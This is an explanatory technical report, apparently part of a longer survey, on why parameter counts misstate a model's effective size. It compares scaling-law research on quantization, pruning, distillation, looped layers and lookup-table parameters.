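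### Why more training can hurt

The second result concerns models that train at 16 bits and are rounded afterwards. Kumar and colleagues found that the increase in loss from rounding is proportional to

(D^0.51 / N^0.34) × e^(−P/0.59)

where P is the number of bits per weight after rounding. Removing one bit multiplies the damage by about 5.4. Doubling the training tokens multiplies it by 1.4, while doubling the parameters divides it by about 1.3.

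Longer training lowers a model's loss before quantization, by less and less as training goes on, but it also increases the damage from rounding. Eventually the damage grows faster than the loss falls, and further training makes the quantized model worse. The team saw this in its smallest model, which had 30 million parameters. By the formula, each extra bit makes the point where training starts to hurt come about five times later, so at 8 bits it is too far off to matter.

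Small, overtrained models are the most vulnerable to damage from quantization. Developers overtrain a model to make it cheap to run, and users quantize it for the same reason. Llama 3 8B had about 2,000 training tokens per parameter, and the formula implies that quantizing it would raise its loss about twice as much as quantizing the 70-billion-parameter version, which trained on a similar amount of text.

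Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, dispute that the amount of training data causes the damage from rounding. They quantized hundreds of intermediate versions of open models with up to 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. In SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, the damage rose early and then stayed roughly level for about 10 trillion tokens. It jumped only when the developers lowered the learning rate at the end of training.

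Kumar's team had lowered the learning rate gradually over the whole run. When Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues repeated the experiment with that schedule, they also found that the damage grew with the amount of data. When they instead kept the learning rate constant until a short decline at the end, the damage grew more slowly in a model with 70 million parameters and did not grow in one with 160 million. Kumar's team had also found the effect with a second schedule, but that one lowered the learning rate throughout the run too.

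Both teams suspect that the curvature of the loss explains the damage. Rounding moves the weights slightly away from a minimum of the loss, which increases the loss more when the curvature is high. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues measured the curvature in their 160-million-parameter model and found that it rose abruptly as the learning rate fell. They reduced the damage by using a higher learning rate or by averaging several versions of the weights. Their evidence suggests that training on more data does not necessarily harm quantized models. But developers nearly always lower the learning rate before releasing a model, so the damage remains a practical problem.

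### One multiplier for each format

Frantar, Evci and colleagues (2025), in *Compression Scaling Laws*, use a simpler formula that covers any kind of compression, C:

L = a / (N × eff(C))^b + c / D^d + e

The efficiency factor eff(C) is the value of one compressed parameter relative to a parameter in an uncompressed 16-bit model. It is the same for every N and D, so a few small training runs should be enough to measure it. The team trained Llama-type models from scratch in each format, and also tried sparsity, which sets a share of the weights to zero. The last column multiplies each factor by the reduction in stored bits, ignoring the space needed to store scale factors and the positions of the zeros.

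| Format | Value per parameter | Value per stored bit |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, uncompressed | 1 | 1 |
| 4-bit weights | 0.923 | 3.69 |
| 2-bit weights | 0.702 | 5.62 |
| 1-bit weights | 0.466 | 7.46 |
| 8-bit weights and activations | 0.857 | 1.71 |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 0.747 | 2.99 |
| 2-bit weights and activations | 0.289 | 2.31 |
| 1-bit weights and activations | 0.067 | 1.07 |
| Half the weights zero | 0.871 | 1.74 |
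| Three quarters of the weights zero | 0.622 | 2.49 |

For 4-bit weights and activations, Kumar's constants give a factor of 0.70 × 0.33, or 0.23, compared with 0.747 here. The two teams rounded different parts of the network in different ways, so these factors depend on the training method as well as the number of bits.

Panferov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Compressed Representations*, predict the factor for a new format from its rounding error. They round random numbers drawn from a bell curve to that format and measure the average squared error. After fitting a curve for one family of formats, such as integers of different lengths, they can use this error to predict the factor for other members of the family without another training run. The method also predicted that 4-bit floating-point numbers would do no better than 4-bit integers, and the results of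 their training runs matched this prediction.

They also found that the factors multiply. With the values in the table, a model with 4-bit weights, half of them zero, would keep about 0.923 × 0.871, or 80%, of its nominal parameter count. The rule held well except at 2 bits, but they tested it only on models with at most 200 million parameters.

### How a format spends its bits

A floating-point number divides its bits between an exponent, which sets the range of values it can represent, and a mantissa, which sets how finely it divides that range. Kumar's law considers only the total. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training*, trained 366 models and found that it fitted poorly, especially for a 3-bit format with one exponent bit and one mantissa bit. They kept Chinchilla's formula and added a penalty:

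penalty = (D^β / N^α) × log₂(block size) / (γ × (x + 0.5)^δ × (m + 0.5)^ν)

Here x and m are the numbers of exponent and mantissa bits, and the Greek letters are fitted constants. Exponent bits helped slightly more than mantissa bits. Larger blocks increase the penalty, as the rounding example suggests. Sun and colleagues estimate that the most efficient precision is between 4 and 8 bits over a wide range of training budgets.

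Their penalty grows with D, so too much text could harm even a model trained at low precision from the start. Frantar's formula includes no such effect. Frantar's team doubled the training text for two formats, and the same factors still predicted the results. But models may train on a hundred times Chinchilla's ratio, so doubling the text is a limited test.

*Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) shows how much a model's loss can vary at a fixed number of bits. It compares ten 4-bit training methods on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. After 160 billion tokens, the loss was between 0.87% and 6.53% higher than that of a 16-bit run, depending on the method. The best method kept the last four blocks of layers at 16 bits.

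### Models trained at 8 and 4 bits

DeepSeek trained V3 at 8 bits and reported a loss close to that of a 16-bit baseline. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, stores its experts at 4 bits and everything else at 8, and was trained with rounding to 4 bits. Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking with 4-bit integers instead of floating-point numbers. *INT4 vs FP4*, an article on Hugging Face, attributes the choice of integers to export controls, which keep Blackwell chips from Moonshot and many of its users.

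In one of the most detailed published comparisons, Nvidia trained two copies of a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, one at 8 bits and one mostly at 4. The 4-bit copy's loss was less than 1% higher than the 8-bit copy's for most of the run and slightly more than 1.5% higher at the end. The 4-bit copy scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, compared with 62.62% for the 8-bit copy. It did better on grade-school mathematics (92.3% against 89.1%) and worse on programming (56.7% against 59.5%).

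These scores make the 4-bit format look better than it is, because about 16% of the main layers, the attention calculations and the embeddings stayed at 16 bits, and because Nvidia ran both copies at 16 bits for the tests. The 1.5% increase in loss may also be a larger difference than it looks. If the corrected Chinchilla formula applied to this model, that increase would be equivalent to shrinking it from 12 billion parameters to about 7 billion, or 59% of its size. The corresponding figure is 87% using Frantar's factors for 4 and 8 bits, and 23% using Kumar's. The comparison is rough, because Chinchilla's constants come from different text and a different vocabulary.

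By October 2026 the gap had narrowed. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) combined the best parts of several methods and trained two models on a trillion tokens each. The loss was less than 1.2% higher than with 16-bit training for a dense model with 8 billion parameters, and less than 0.81% higher for a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion. Both models kept the last 15% of their layers at 16 bits. When the team rounded every layer of the 8-billion-parameter model, training broke down after about 300 billion tokens.

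These late failures are a reason to distrust laws fitted to short runs. Agrusa and colleagues found that weaker methods often looked better at first, and that the ranking of methods did not settle until well after 150 billion tokens. Kumar's longest runs trained on 26 billion tokens. In both the Nvidia run and these newer ones, the gap widened as the learning rate fell, much as Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues had found for rounding after training.

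### Total bits as a measure of size

Since a parameter's usefulness depends on its precision, one could measure a model by its total bits, the number of parameters multiplied by the bits in each. A model with 30 billion parameters at 8 bits and one with 60 billion at 4 bits would then be the same size, at 240 billion bits.

Dettmers and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *The case for 4-bit precision*, ran more than 35,000 experiments on models with 19 million to 176 billion parameters, rounding the weights to fewer bits after training. For a given number of total bits, accuracy rose as precision fell from 16 bits to 4, so it was better to have more parameters with fewer bits each. At 3 bits the pattern reversed, and the largest models in two families did little better than guessing. Total bits predicted accuracy well only among models with the same precision, where parameter count would have predicted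 it equally well.

In Frantar's table, every value per parameter would be 1 if parameter count measured effective size perfectly, and every value per stored bit would be 1 if total bits did. Parameter count is the better measure for every format that rounds only the weights. At 4 bits, it overstates the model's effective size by 8%, while total bits understates it by a factor of 3.7. Total bits is better only when activations are also rounded to 2 bits or fewer.

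The most efficient number of bits also depends on the rounding method. Dettmers and Zettlemoyer found 4 bits best for rounding after training, whereas Frantar's models, which were trained with rounded weights, kept gaining performance per bit as precision fell to 1 bit. A conversion from total bits to performance would therefore need to specify how and when the weights were rounded.

It would also have to specify which kind of performance. In *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models*, Ayadi, Daróczi and colleagues (2026) tested Llama models with 1 to 70 billion parameters at various precisions. Accuracy on trivia questions rose steadily with total bits, but medium-sized models at 4 bits did best on a test of how well a model's uncertainty separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

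A model's total number of bits is a good measure of the memory it needs, and often of its speed when it serves few users at once. Dettmers and Zettlemoyer cite a 3-bit version of a 175-billion-parameter model that had 5.3 times fewer bits than the original and ran up to 4.5 times as fast.

A legal measure of capability based on a model's size in bits would be easy to get around. After training, a developer could convert a 70-billion-parameter model from 16 bits per parameter to 4, which would cut its size from 1,120 billion bits to 280 billion with little loss of performance and no change in its parameter count.

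## Pruning and distillation: doing the same work with fewer parameters

Unlike quantization, pruning and distillation reduce a model's parameter count. Pruning removes parameters from a model, and distillation trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. Both can produce models that score almost as well as much larger ones. The evidence suggests that a finished model can often do without parameters that helped during training, but not that most of its parameters were never needed. How many it can lose depends on the task.

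### Weights, patterns and layers

The most flexible kind of pruning sets individual weights to zero wherever that does the least harm. The matrices keep their dimensions, so any saving depends on how the software handles the zeros. The software can save memory by storing only the nonzero weights, plus one bit per position to mark where they belong. If half of a 16-bit model's weights are zero, this takes an average of 8 + 1 = 9 bits per original weight, which saves 44% of the memory. Speed is harder to gain because chips don't skip irregularly placed zeros efficiently.

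A stricter kind of pruning requires two zeros in every group of four neighbouring weights. Recent Nvidia chips can use this 2:4 pattern to run faster. But the pattern removes two weights from every group, even when three or four are important.

Layer pruning deletes layers and leaves an ordinary, shallower model with fewer parameters. Pruning that sets scattered individual parameters to zero makes the count ambiguous. A model with 10 billion parameters, half of them zero, could reasonably be listed at either 10 billion or 5 billion.

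### SparseGPT step by step

The simplest pruning rule is to remove the weights closest to zero, but this does not account for how other weights can compensate. Suppose an output is 0.3 × x₁ + 0.5 × x₂, where the two inputs vary equally around zero and have a correlation of 0.9. If the first weight is deleted, raising the second to 0.77 makes the average squared error 81% smaller than leaving it at 0.5.

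Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*, applied this correction to very large models. Their program works through the model one layer at a time:

1. It runs 128 passages of web text through the model and records how the inputs to each matrix vary together.
2. It takes 128 columns of the matrix and estimates how much error the removal of each weight would cause after the best correction. It selects the weights with the smallest errors, up to the chosen share.
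3. It goes through those columns from left to right. Each time it sets a weight to zero, it adjusts the weights further to the right in the same row to compensate.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for the rest of the matrix, then moves on to the next layer.

Frantar and Alistarh's pruning method requires no retraining and can prune a 175-billion-parameter model on a single chip in about four hours. They tested it on OPT, a family of open models from Meta, and measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. Lower perplexity is better.

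| OPT model | Unpruned | Half the weights removed | 2:4 pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | 12.47 | 13.48 | 17.18 |
| 13 billion | 10.13 | 11.17 | 12.96 |
| 66 billion | 9.34 | 9.32 | 10.09 |
| 175 billion | 8.35 | 8.21 | 8.74 |

The largest model did slightly better on this text with half its weights removed, though the improvement seems specific to the dataset. Its average accuracy on five other tasks hardly changed, going from 70.3% to 70.5%. Simply removing the smallest weights instead raised its perplexity to about 43,000.

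### Removing half the layers

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, pruned open models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters. Each layer of a transformer adds its result to the vector, or list of numbers, that represents a token. If a block of layers barely changes the vector's direction, the layers after it would receive almost the same input without the block. The team measured this change for every block of a given length, deleted the block with the smallest change, and repaired some of the damage with a little more training. The best blocks to delete were usually deep in the model but seldom included the last layer.

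As the team removed more layers, scores on the MMLU exam held steady, then fell abruptly to the level of guessing. The drop came after it had removed 45% to 55% of the layers in Meta's Llama 2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Microsoft's Phi-2 and 20% in Alibaba's Qwen models. Llama 2 70B could therefore lose almost half of its 80 layers and still answer exam questions about as well as before.

Loss on ordinary text, however, rose steadily as the team removed more layers. Scores on grade-school mathematics and on a test of common sense fell as soon as the team removed any layers. Gromov and colleagues suggest that the deeper layers matter more for reasoning than for stored knowledge.

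Any one layer's contribution is also hard to determine. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (2026) explains that the harm from removing two groups of layers together generally differs from the sum of the harms from removing each group separately, because each removal changes the inputs to the remaining layers. A layer that seems dispensable when removed alone may therefore be essential after neighbouring layers are removed.

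### Were the removed parameters unnecessary?

A large model could perform almost as well after pruning even if all its parameters were useful, because loss depends only weakly on size at that scale. If pruning had the same effect as making a model a fifth smaller, then by the corrected Chinchilla formula it would raise the loss by about 0.06 for a model with 125 million parameters but by only 0.005 for one with 175 billion, which would be hard to notice. The largest OPT model also had fewer than two training tokens per parameter, so it was limited much more by data than by parameters. Its resistance to pruning is therefore weak evidence about models trained on hundreds of tokens per parameter.

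Pruned networks usually learn less well when researchers retrain them from new random values, which helps explain why developers don't train only the surviving parameters from the start. As a reason for this, Frankle and Carbin (2018) proposed in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* that a large network contains a small sub-network that could have reached the same accuracy alone, in no more training steps, if it kept its original starting values. To find such a "winning ticket", they trained a network, removed its smallest weights, reset the remaining weights to their starting values and trained again, usually over many rounds.

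One of their networks had 266,000 weights and recognized handwritten digits. A winning ticket with 21% of the weights reached its best point 38% sooner than the full network, and one with 3.6% matched the full network's accuracy. These results depended on the weights' starting values. When the researchers gave the same sub-networks new random starting values, accuracy fell below the full network's with 21% of the weights left. With the original starting values, accuracy didn't fall below that level until only 2.9% were left.

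So a small sub-network was enough, but finding it meant training the large one first. If each round removes about 20% of the remaining weights, it takes around 15 rounds to get down to 3.6% of the original number. Frankle and Carbin conjectured that large networks are easier to train because they contain more possible winning tickets. If so, the extra parameters improve the chance that training succeeds, but most of them are useless afterwards. The evidence comes from small image networks, since repeating the search on a large language model would take far too much compute.

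### The sparse scaling law

Developers can also prune during a single training run. Frantar, Riquelme and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Sparsely-Connected Foundation Models*, trained 160 language and image models, removing weights gradually between 25% and 75% of the way through most of the runs. They fitted this formula:

L = (a × (1 − S)^b + c) / N^d + (e/D)^f + g

S is the share of weights removed, N is the number that remain, D is the amount of training data, and the lowercase letters are fitted constants. The expression in brackets shrinks as S grows, so for a given number of remaining weights, a model that started larger has a lower loss. The data term does not involve S, so this benefit is equivalent to multiplying the model's size by a constant, however long training lasts.

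For the language models, the constants were as follows:

| Share removed | Equivalent dense size, per remaining parameter | Equivalent dense size, per original parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.59 | 0.80 |
| 75% | 2.16 | 0.54 |
| 87.5% | 2.63 | 0.33 |

A model that starts with 4 billion parameters and ends with 1 billion performs like a dense model with 2.16 billion, so its final parameter count understates its effective size by more than half. The removed parameters were still useful, because a dense model with all 4 billion would have performed better. The later compression law by Frantar and colleagues, based on better-tuned training, gives somewhat higher values per original parameter for the first two rows.

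Fixed patterns do less well than free choice of weights at high levels of pruning. The 2:4 pattern, which keeps two weights in every four, has a multiplier of 1.56 per remaining parameter, close to the 1.59 for free choice. Keeping one weight in every four raises the multiplier to only 1.62, compared with 2.16 for free choice.

Starting larger also takes more compute, which could have been used to train a dense model on more text. Frantar and colleagues calculated the ratio of training tokens to parameters at which pruning half the weights becomes the better use of compute. If chips could skip every zeroed weight during training, the threshold would be less than three times Chinchilla's ratio. If pruning saves no compute during training, the threshold is about 5 times Chinchilla's ratio for image models and 70 times for language models.

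### Average parameters over training

Jin, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *The Journey Matters*, propose a simpler rule. They keep Chinchilla's formula but replace N with the average number of parameters over all training steps. For a dense model, this average is its parameter count.

In the recommended schedule, a model uses a quarter of its training compute at full size, half while it shrinks and a quarter at its final size. For a model that shrinks from 1 billion parameters to 200 million, this puts about 10% of the training steps in the first phase, 40% in the second and 50% in the third, because each step takes less compute as the model gets smaller. The parameter count averages about 400 million across all steps. By the rule, the model should therefore match a dense 400-million-parameter model trained on the same text, although it ends up half that size.

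The rule predicted the loss of 30 models, which had 58 to 468 million parameters before pruning, with an average error of 0.016. The error was largest, at 0.03, for models that had 60% of their weights removed. That is as big as the difference in loss that the corrected formula predicts between Gopher and Chinchilla, so the rule is useful but fairly rough.

The earlier experiments offer another check, because their pruning schedule determines the average count. If the rule held exactly, the last two columns would match:

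| Share removed | Average count, per remaining parameter | Equivalent dense size, per remaining parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.38 | 1.59 |
| 75% | 2.13 | 2.16 |
| 87.5% | 3.63 | 2.63 |

The agreement is excellent at 75% but poor at 87.5%, which is beyond the 80% that Jin and colleagues tested. Both studies used small models and only simulated the compute savings. Both studies still indicate that the final parameter count is the wrong number to use in a scaling law for a pruned model. The right number depends on the model's training history, which nobody can read from the finished weights.

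### Facts, prompts and unfinished reasoning

Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, tested which abilities pruning damages first. They used SparseGPT to prune two OPT and two LLaMA models with 13 to 33 billion parameters. Some questions required the models to recall facts from training. Others came with a passage that supplied the answer, and in one test that answer contradicted the true one, so recalling the fact would not help. Other tasks required the models to infer a rule from 32 numerical examples in the prompt. The table shows how much the team could prune before average accuracy fell by more than 5% of its original value.

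| Task | Share of weights removed |
|---|---|
| Recalling facts (two datasets) | 30% and 40% |
| Finding the answer in a passage (two datasets) | 50% and 60% |
| Following a passage that contradicts known facts | 70% |
| Learning a rule from examples (three kinds) | 60%, 60% and 70% |

Choosing a smaller dense model had a similar effect. Going from the 30-billion-parameter OPT model to the 13-billion one reduced accuracy on recall by more than 5%, while a 6.7-billion model was good enough for questions that came with a passage. Jin and colleagues suggest that the number of parameters needed to store facts grows in proportion to the number of facts, whereas one small mechanism may be able to learn many different rules from a prompt.

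Gromov's results seem to conflict with this, since models that lost layers retained their knowledge but not their mathematical ability. Two differences between the experiments could explain the conflict. Gromov's team removed deep layers, while SparseGPT prunes every layer, including the early ones that may store facts. MMLU also offers four possible answers, and recognizing the right one is easier than producing it. Neither experiment establishes what share of its parameters a model can generally do without.

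Newer work examines reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *To Reason but Not to Stop*, pruned several of them with SparseGPT and gave them mathematics problems that the unpruned versions had solved. The results for a model with 7 billion parameters were:

| Share removed | Correct | Wrong | Never finished |
|---|---|---|---|
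| 50% | 91.7% | 4.5% | 3.8% |
| 60% | 77.8% | 5.4% | 16.8% |

Almost all the extra failures were attempts that hit the length limit. At 60% pruning, the model had already written the right answer in 41% of its unfinished attempts, typically about an eighth of the way through, and then kept repeating or rechecking itself. On a harder set of problems, quadrupling the length limit barely improved accuracy. A small correction to the model's activations, with no change to its weights, helped it stop and raised its score. The drop in benchmark score had therefore overstated the loss of reasoning ability. At 70%, the damage was more severe, and the model mostly failed to detect when it should stop.

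Scores also depend on the sample text that guides the pruning. *Reasoning Models Can be Accurately Pruned Via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction* (2025) removed half the weights of a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. The pruned model solved 36% of a set of mathematics problems when the sample was web text, and 66% when the sample included the model's own reasoning. According to *OBC-Prune* (2026), the unpruned model solves 80%. Estimates of how many parameters a model needs therefore depend partly on how good the pruning method is.

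### Learning from a larger model

In ordinary training, a model learns from the one token that actually came next. In distillation, a trained model, called the teacher, assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the smaller student learns to reproduce those probabilities. After "The cat sat on the", the text might continue with "mat". The teacher might give "mat" 40%, "floor" 20% and "sofa" 10%, so the student learns from one example that all three are plausible. Its training loss is

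loss = −sum of (teacher's probability × log of student's probability)

over the whole vocabulary. Researchers still disagree about why this works so well.

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues at Apple studied distillation in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), using teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. They found that a student's loss depends on its own size, the amount of text it trains on and the teacher's loss. The teacher's parameter count matters only through its effect on the teacher's loss, so a small, well-trained teacher can be as useful as a larger one with the same loss. A better teacher does not always help, because past a certain point the student can no longer imitate it well and the student's loss rises.

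Distillation beats ordinary training when a teacher already exists or will have other uses, and the student's training budget is below a limit that rises with the student's size. Above that limit, ordinary training does as well or better. If the developer has to train a teacher for just one student, ordinary training always gives a lower loss for the same total compute. These results concern loss on English web text, so they do not show whether the same limits apply to reasoning.

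Frantar and colleagues found a similar pattern for pruning. Removing half or three quarters of the weights from an existing image model took less than a quarter of the data needed to train an equally good sparse model from scratch. When they included the data used to train the original model, pruning took about four times as much data as training from scratch. A small model can therefore take little additional training if a large one has already been trained.

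A student's own parameters and training tokens reveal only part of that cost. Suppose a student with 1 billion parameters learns from a teacher with 10 billion:

| Step | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Train the teacher | 200 billion | 12 × 10²¹ |
| Run the teacher to produce probabilities | 1 trillion | 20 × 10²¹ |
| Train the student | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²¹ |

The rule C ≈ 6ND, applied to the student, accounts for only 16% of the total compute. The law's definition of training compute determines whether the rest counts toward a legal compute threshold.

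DeepSeek used a looser form of distillation in January 2025. It trained smaller Qwen and Llama models on worked solutions generated by its reasoning model R1, which has 671 billion parameters, like DeepSeek-V3. *When Reasoning Meets Compression* (2025) found that the students with 32 and 70 billion parameters scored close to R1 on reasoning tests. Part of the apparent reduction in size comes from comparing dense students with the total parameter count of R1, a mixture-of-experts model. R1 uses 37 billion parameters per token, about half as many as the 70-billion-parameter student. But the student with 1.5 billion parameters, which solves 80% of the mathematics problems above, is far smaller than R1 by either count.

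The students have the same parameter counts as the Qwen and Llama models they started from. Their abilities come partly from those models' original training and partly from R1's.

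## Reused weights, lookup tables and longer reasoning

The parameter count is also misleading when a model uses its parameters an unusual number of times. The estimate of 2N operations per token assumes that the model uses each parameter about once, but some newer models run the same layers many times, and others store billions of parameters that they only look up. Any language model can also do more work on a question by writing a longer answer or several answers.

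### Running the same layers again

A looped model, also called a recurrent-depth model, passes each token through some of its layers repeatedly. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained one with 3.5 billion parameters on about 800 billion tokens. It works in three stages:

1. Two layers turn the input into rows of internal numbers.
2. A block of four layers processes these rows. It then runs again on its own output combined with the result of stage 1, as many times as the user chooses.
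3. Two final layers turn the last result into a prediction.

The model stores eight layers, but with 32 passes through the four-layer block, a token goes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. The block has 1.5 billion parameters, the other four layers have 1.5 billion, and the embedding table, which also serves as the output layer, has 0.5 billion. With 32 passes, each token therefore takes as much arithmetic as it would in a dense model with 1.5 + 32 × 1.5 + 0.5 = 50 billion parameters.

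Geiping and colleagues varied the number of passes at random during training, averaging 32, so that the finished model would work at many depths. These are its percentage scores on SciQ (school science questions), HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) and the MMLU exam. Random guessing would score 25% on each.

| Passes | SciQ | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.1 | 29.3 | 23.6 |
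| 4 | 84.8 | 36.1 | 23.3 |
| 8 | 91.5 | 45.1 | 24.9 |
| 16 | 93.6 | 48.7 | 29.2 |
| 32 | 93.5 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The looped model solved no grade-school mathematics problems with one pass and 35% to 42% with 32 passes, using the same weights. The range depends on how strictly the answers were marked. OLMo-7B, which has twice the parameters and three times the training text, solved 6% to 7%, although the looped model's training text was weighted heavily towards mathematics and code.

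Looping does not help automatically. In an earlier training run, the model learned to ignore the output of the previous pass, and it predicted text no better with 32 passes than with one.

### What a pass is worth

Geiping's team also trained a version that ran the block only once. After training on 180 billion tokens, it solved about 2% of the mathematics problems, while the looped version solved about 10%. But the looped version had used far more compute, which could have been used to train a larger ordinary model.

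Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, made that comparison. They trained 116 models in which every token went through 20 layers. In the ordinary models all 20 were different, while the looped ones reused a smaller block two, four or eight times. Their law replaces N in Chinchilla's formula with

effective N = N_once + r^0.46 × N_looped

where r is the number of passes, N_looped is the number of parameters in the repeated block and N_once is the number outside it. The reference is an ordinary transformer trained on the same number of tokens. A block of 100 million parameters that runs four times counts as 100 × 4^0.46, or 189 million, but needs as much arithmetic as 400 million. In one of their examples, a looped model with 410 million parameters performs like an ordinary one with 580 million and costs as much to train as one with a billion. Looping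 therefore saved memory but wasted training compute, at least as measured by loss. When the team trained a pair of models with about 20 times the largest budget used in the fit, the looped one was still behind by a similar margin.

The exponent depends on how the model is built and trained. It fell to 0.38 when the team calculated adjustments from only the later passes, a common shortcut that Geiping's team had also used. It rose to 0.65 when they gave the model two parallel channels for carrying information between passes. They didn't give the ordinary models a similar improvement, so 0.65 may be somewhat too high.

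A power law has no ceiling, so enough passes could stand in for any number of parameters. Schwethelm and colleagues regard theirs as an approximation for small numbers of passes. Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*, a study at Meta, instead fitted a curve that levels off:

effective N = N + κ₁ × N_looped × (1 − e^(−(r − 1)/κ₂))

The constant κ₁ is the upper limit on what looping can add, and κ₂ sets how quickly the gains approach that limit. The team fitted this law and a power law to models with up to eight passes, then used both to predict the loss with 16 passes. The typical error was 0.009 for the law with a limit and 0.031 for the power law.

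In mixture-of-experts models, the ceiling is higher and takes more passes to reach. A likely reason is that the router can send a token to different experts on each pass, so later passes use parameters that earlier ones did not.

### A puzzle solver with 7 million parameters

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) makes the most extreme claim for weight reuse. Its Tiny Recursive Model has two layers and 7 million parameters. It keeps a current answer and a set of working notes, both stored as numbers. In each cycle, the network updates the notes six times and then the answer once. It runs three cycles per round, for up to 16 rounds. Because each of the seven updates in a cycle uses both layers, this gives up to 2 × 7 × 3 × 16 = 672 layers of computation.

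Jolicoeur-Martineau tested the model on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from two or three pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The small model scored 44.6% on the first version of the benchmark and 7.8% on the harder second version. The paper lists DeepSeek's R1, with 671 billion parameters, at 15.8% and 1.3%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 37.0% and 4.9%. Grok 4 was already well ahead, at 66.7% and 16.0%, and the best large models have since scored much higher. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that Jolicoeur-Martineau's paper won first prize in the competition's paper category.

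The comparison with language models is uneven because the small model is trained directly on the puzzle format and can do nothing else. The version that solved 87.4% of a set of hard Sudokus solved none of a set of mazes. Adding layers made the model worse at Sudoku, probably because it had only 1,000 training puzzles and began to memorize them.

*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) examined a published copy of the model to find the source of its score. The standard test procedure makes 1,000 versions of each puzzle by recolouring, rotating or shifting it, runs the model on each and takes the most common answer. The copy scored 40% with this procedure and 29.25% with a single attempt. Most of the benefit of recursion came from the first of the model's four cycles, after which it already scored 38.25%. Recursion may still matter during training.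 In Jolicoeur-Martineau's Sudoku experiments, accuracy rose from 63.2% with the least recursion to 87.4% with the best amount.

The model also receives an identifier for each puzzle. When Roye-Azar and colleagues replaced the identifiers with blank or random ones, the score fell to zero. Each identifier points to a row of learned numbers, so the model would probably need further training before it could attempt a new puzzle.

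Jolicoeur-Martineau's model has a separate row of 512 numbers for every altered version of every puzzle. With 960 puzzles and 1,000 versions of each, the rows contain about 490 million numbers, so the parameter count of 7 million apparently doesn't include them.

### Parameters that a model only looks up

Unlike looped layers, lookup tables such as the embedding table at a model's input add many parameters but almost no arithmetic, because the program only copies the rows it needs.

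In Google's Gemma 3n, a family of open models for phones and laptops, every layer has its own embedding table. Google named the two models E2B and E4B, where the E stands for "effective", but *Introducing Gemma 3n* lists their raw parameter counts as 5 and 8 billion. According to the *Gemma 3n model overview*, E2B normally loads more than 5 billion parameters, but a device can reduce the number in working memory to 1.91 billion by keeping the per-layer tables in ordinary storage and skipping the parts that handle images and sound.

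The newer Gemma 4 family has models with the same names, but Google DeepMind excludes embedding parameters when it gives their effective sizes. It also uses the letter A, for "active", in the name of a mixture-of-experts model.

| Model | Number behind the label (billions) | Total (billions) | What the label leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3n E2B | 1.91 | over 5 | Per-layer tables, image and sound parts |
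| Gemma 4 E2B | 2.3 | 5.1 | Embedding tables |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 3.8 | 25.2 | Experts not used for a given token |

Gemma 4 E2B's effective parameter count excludes 2.8 billion parameters. The model's vocabulary has 262,000 tokens, so each token uses only about 11,000 of those parameters.

In these names, "effective" describes how much of the model has to be in fast memory or take part in the main calculation. Scaling-law research uses the word differently, for the size of a reference model that performs equally well. A model labelled E2B might perform better than an ordinary model with 2 billion parameters, since the lookup tables also contribute to its predictions.

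DeepSeek has tested how much such tables contribute. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, describe a module called Engram that looks up short phrases instead of single tokens:

1. It takes the last two and the last three tokens, ignoring differences such as capital letters.
2. A fixed formula turns each phrase into several row numbers in a large table. Different phrases sometimes share a row.
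3. The module compares the rows it finds with the model's current state and gives them a weight between 0 and 1, which is low if they don't fit the context.
4. It adds the weighted result to the token's internal numbers.

The team trained four models on the same 262 billion tokens, each with 3.8 billion active parameters. The first Engram model has fewer experts than the ordinary mixture-of-experts model and uses the freed parameters for a lookup table of 5.7 billion parameters. The second Engram model has a table of 18.5 billion parameters.

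| Model | Total (billions) | MMLU | TriviaQA (facts) | BBH (reasoning) | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 4.1 | 48.6 | 33.0 | 42.8 | 15.2 |
| Mixture-of-experts | 26.7 | 57.4 | 48.8 | 50.9 | 28.3 |
| Engram, smaller table | 26.7 | 60.4 | 50.7 | 55.9 | 30.7 |
| Engram, larger table | 39.5 | 60.6 | 51.8 | 57.5 | 30.6 |

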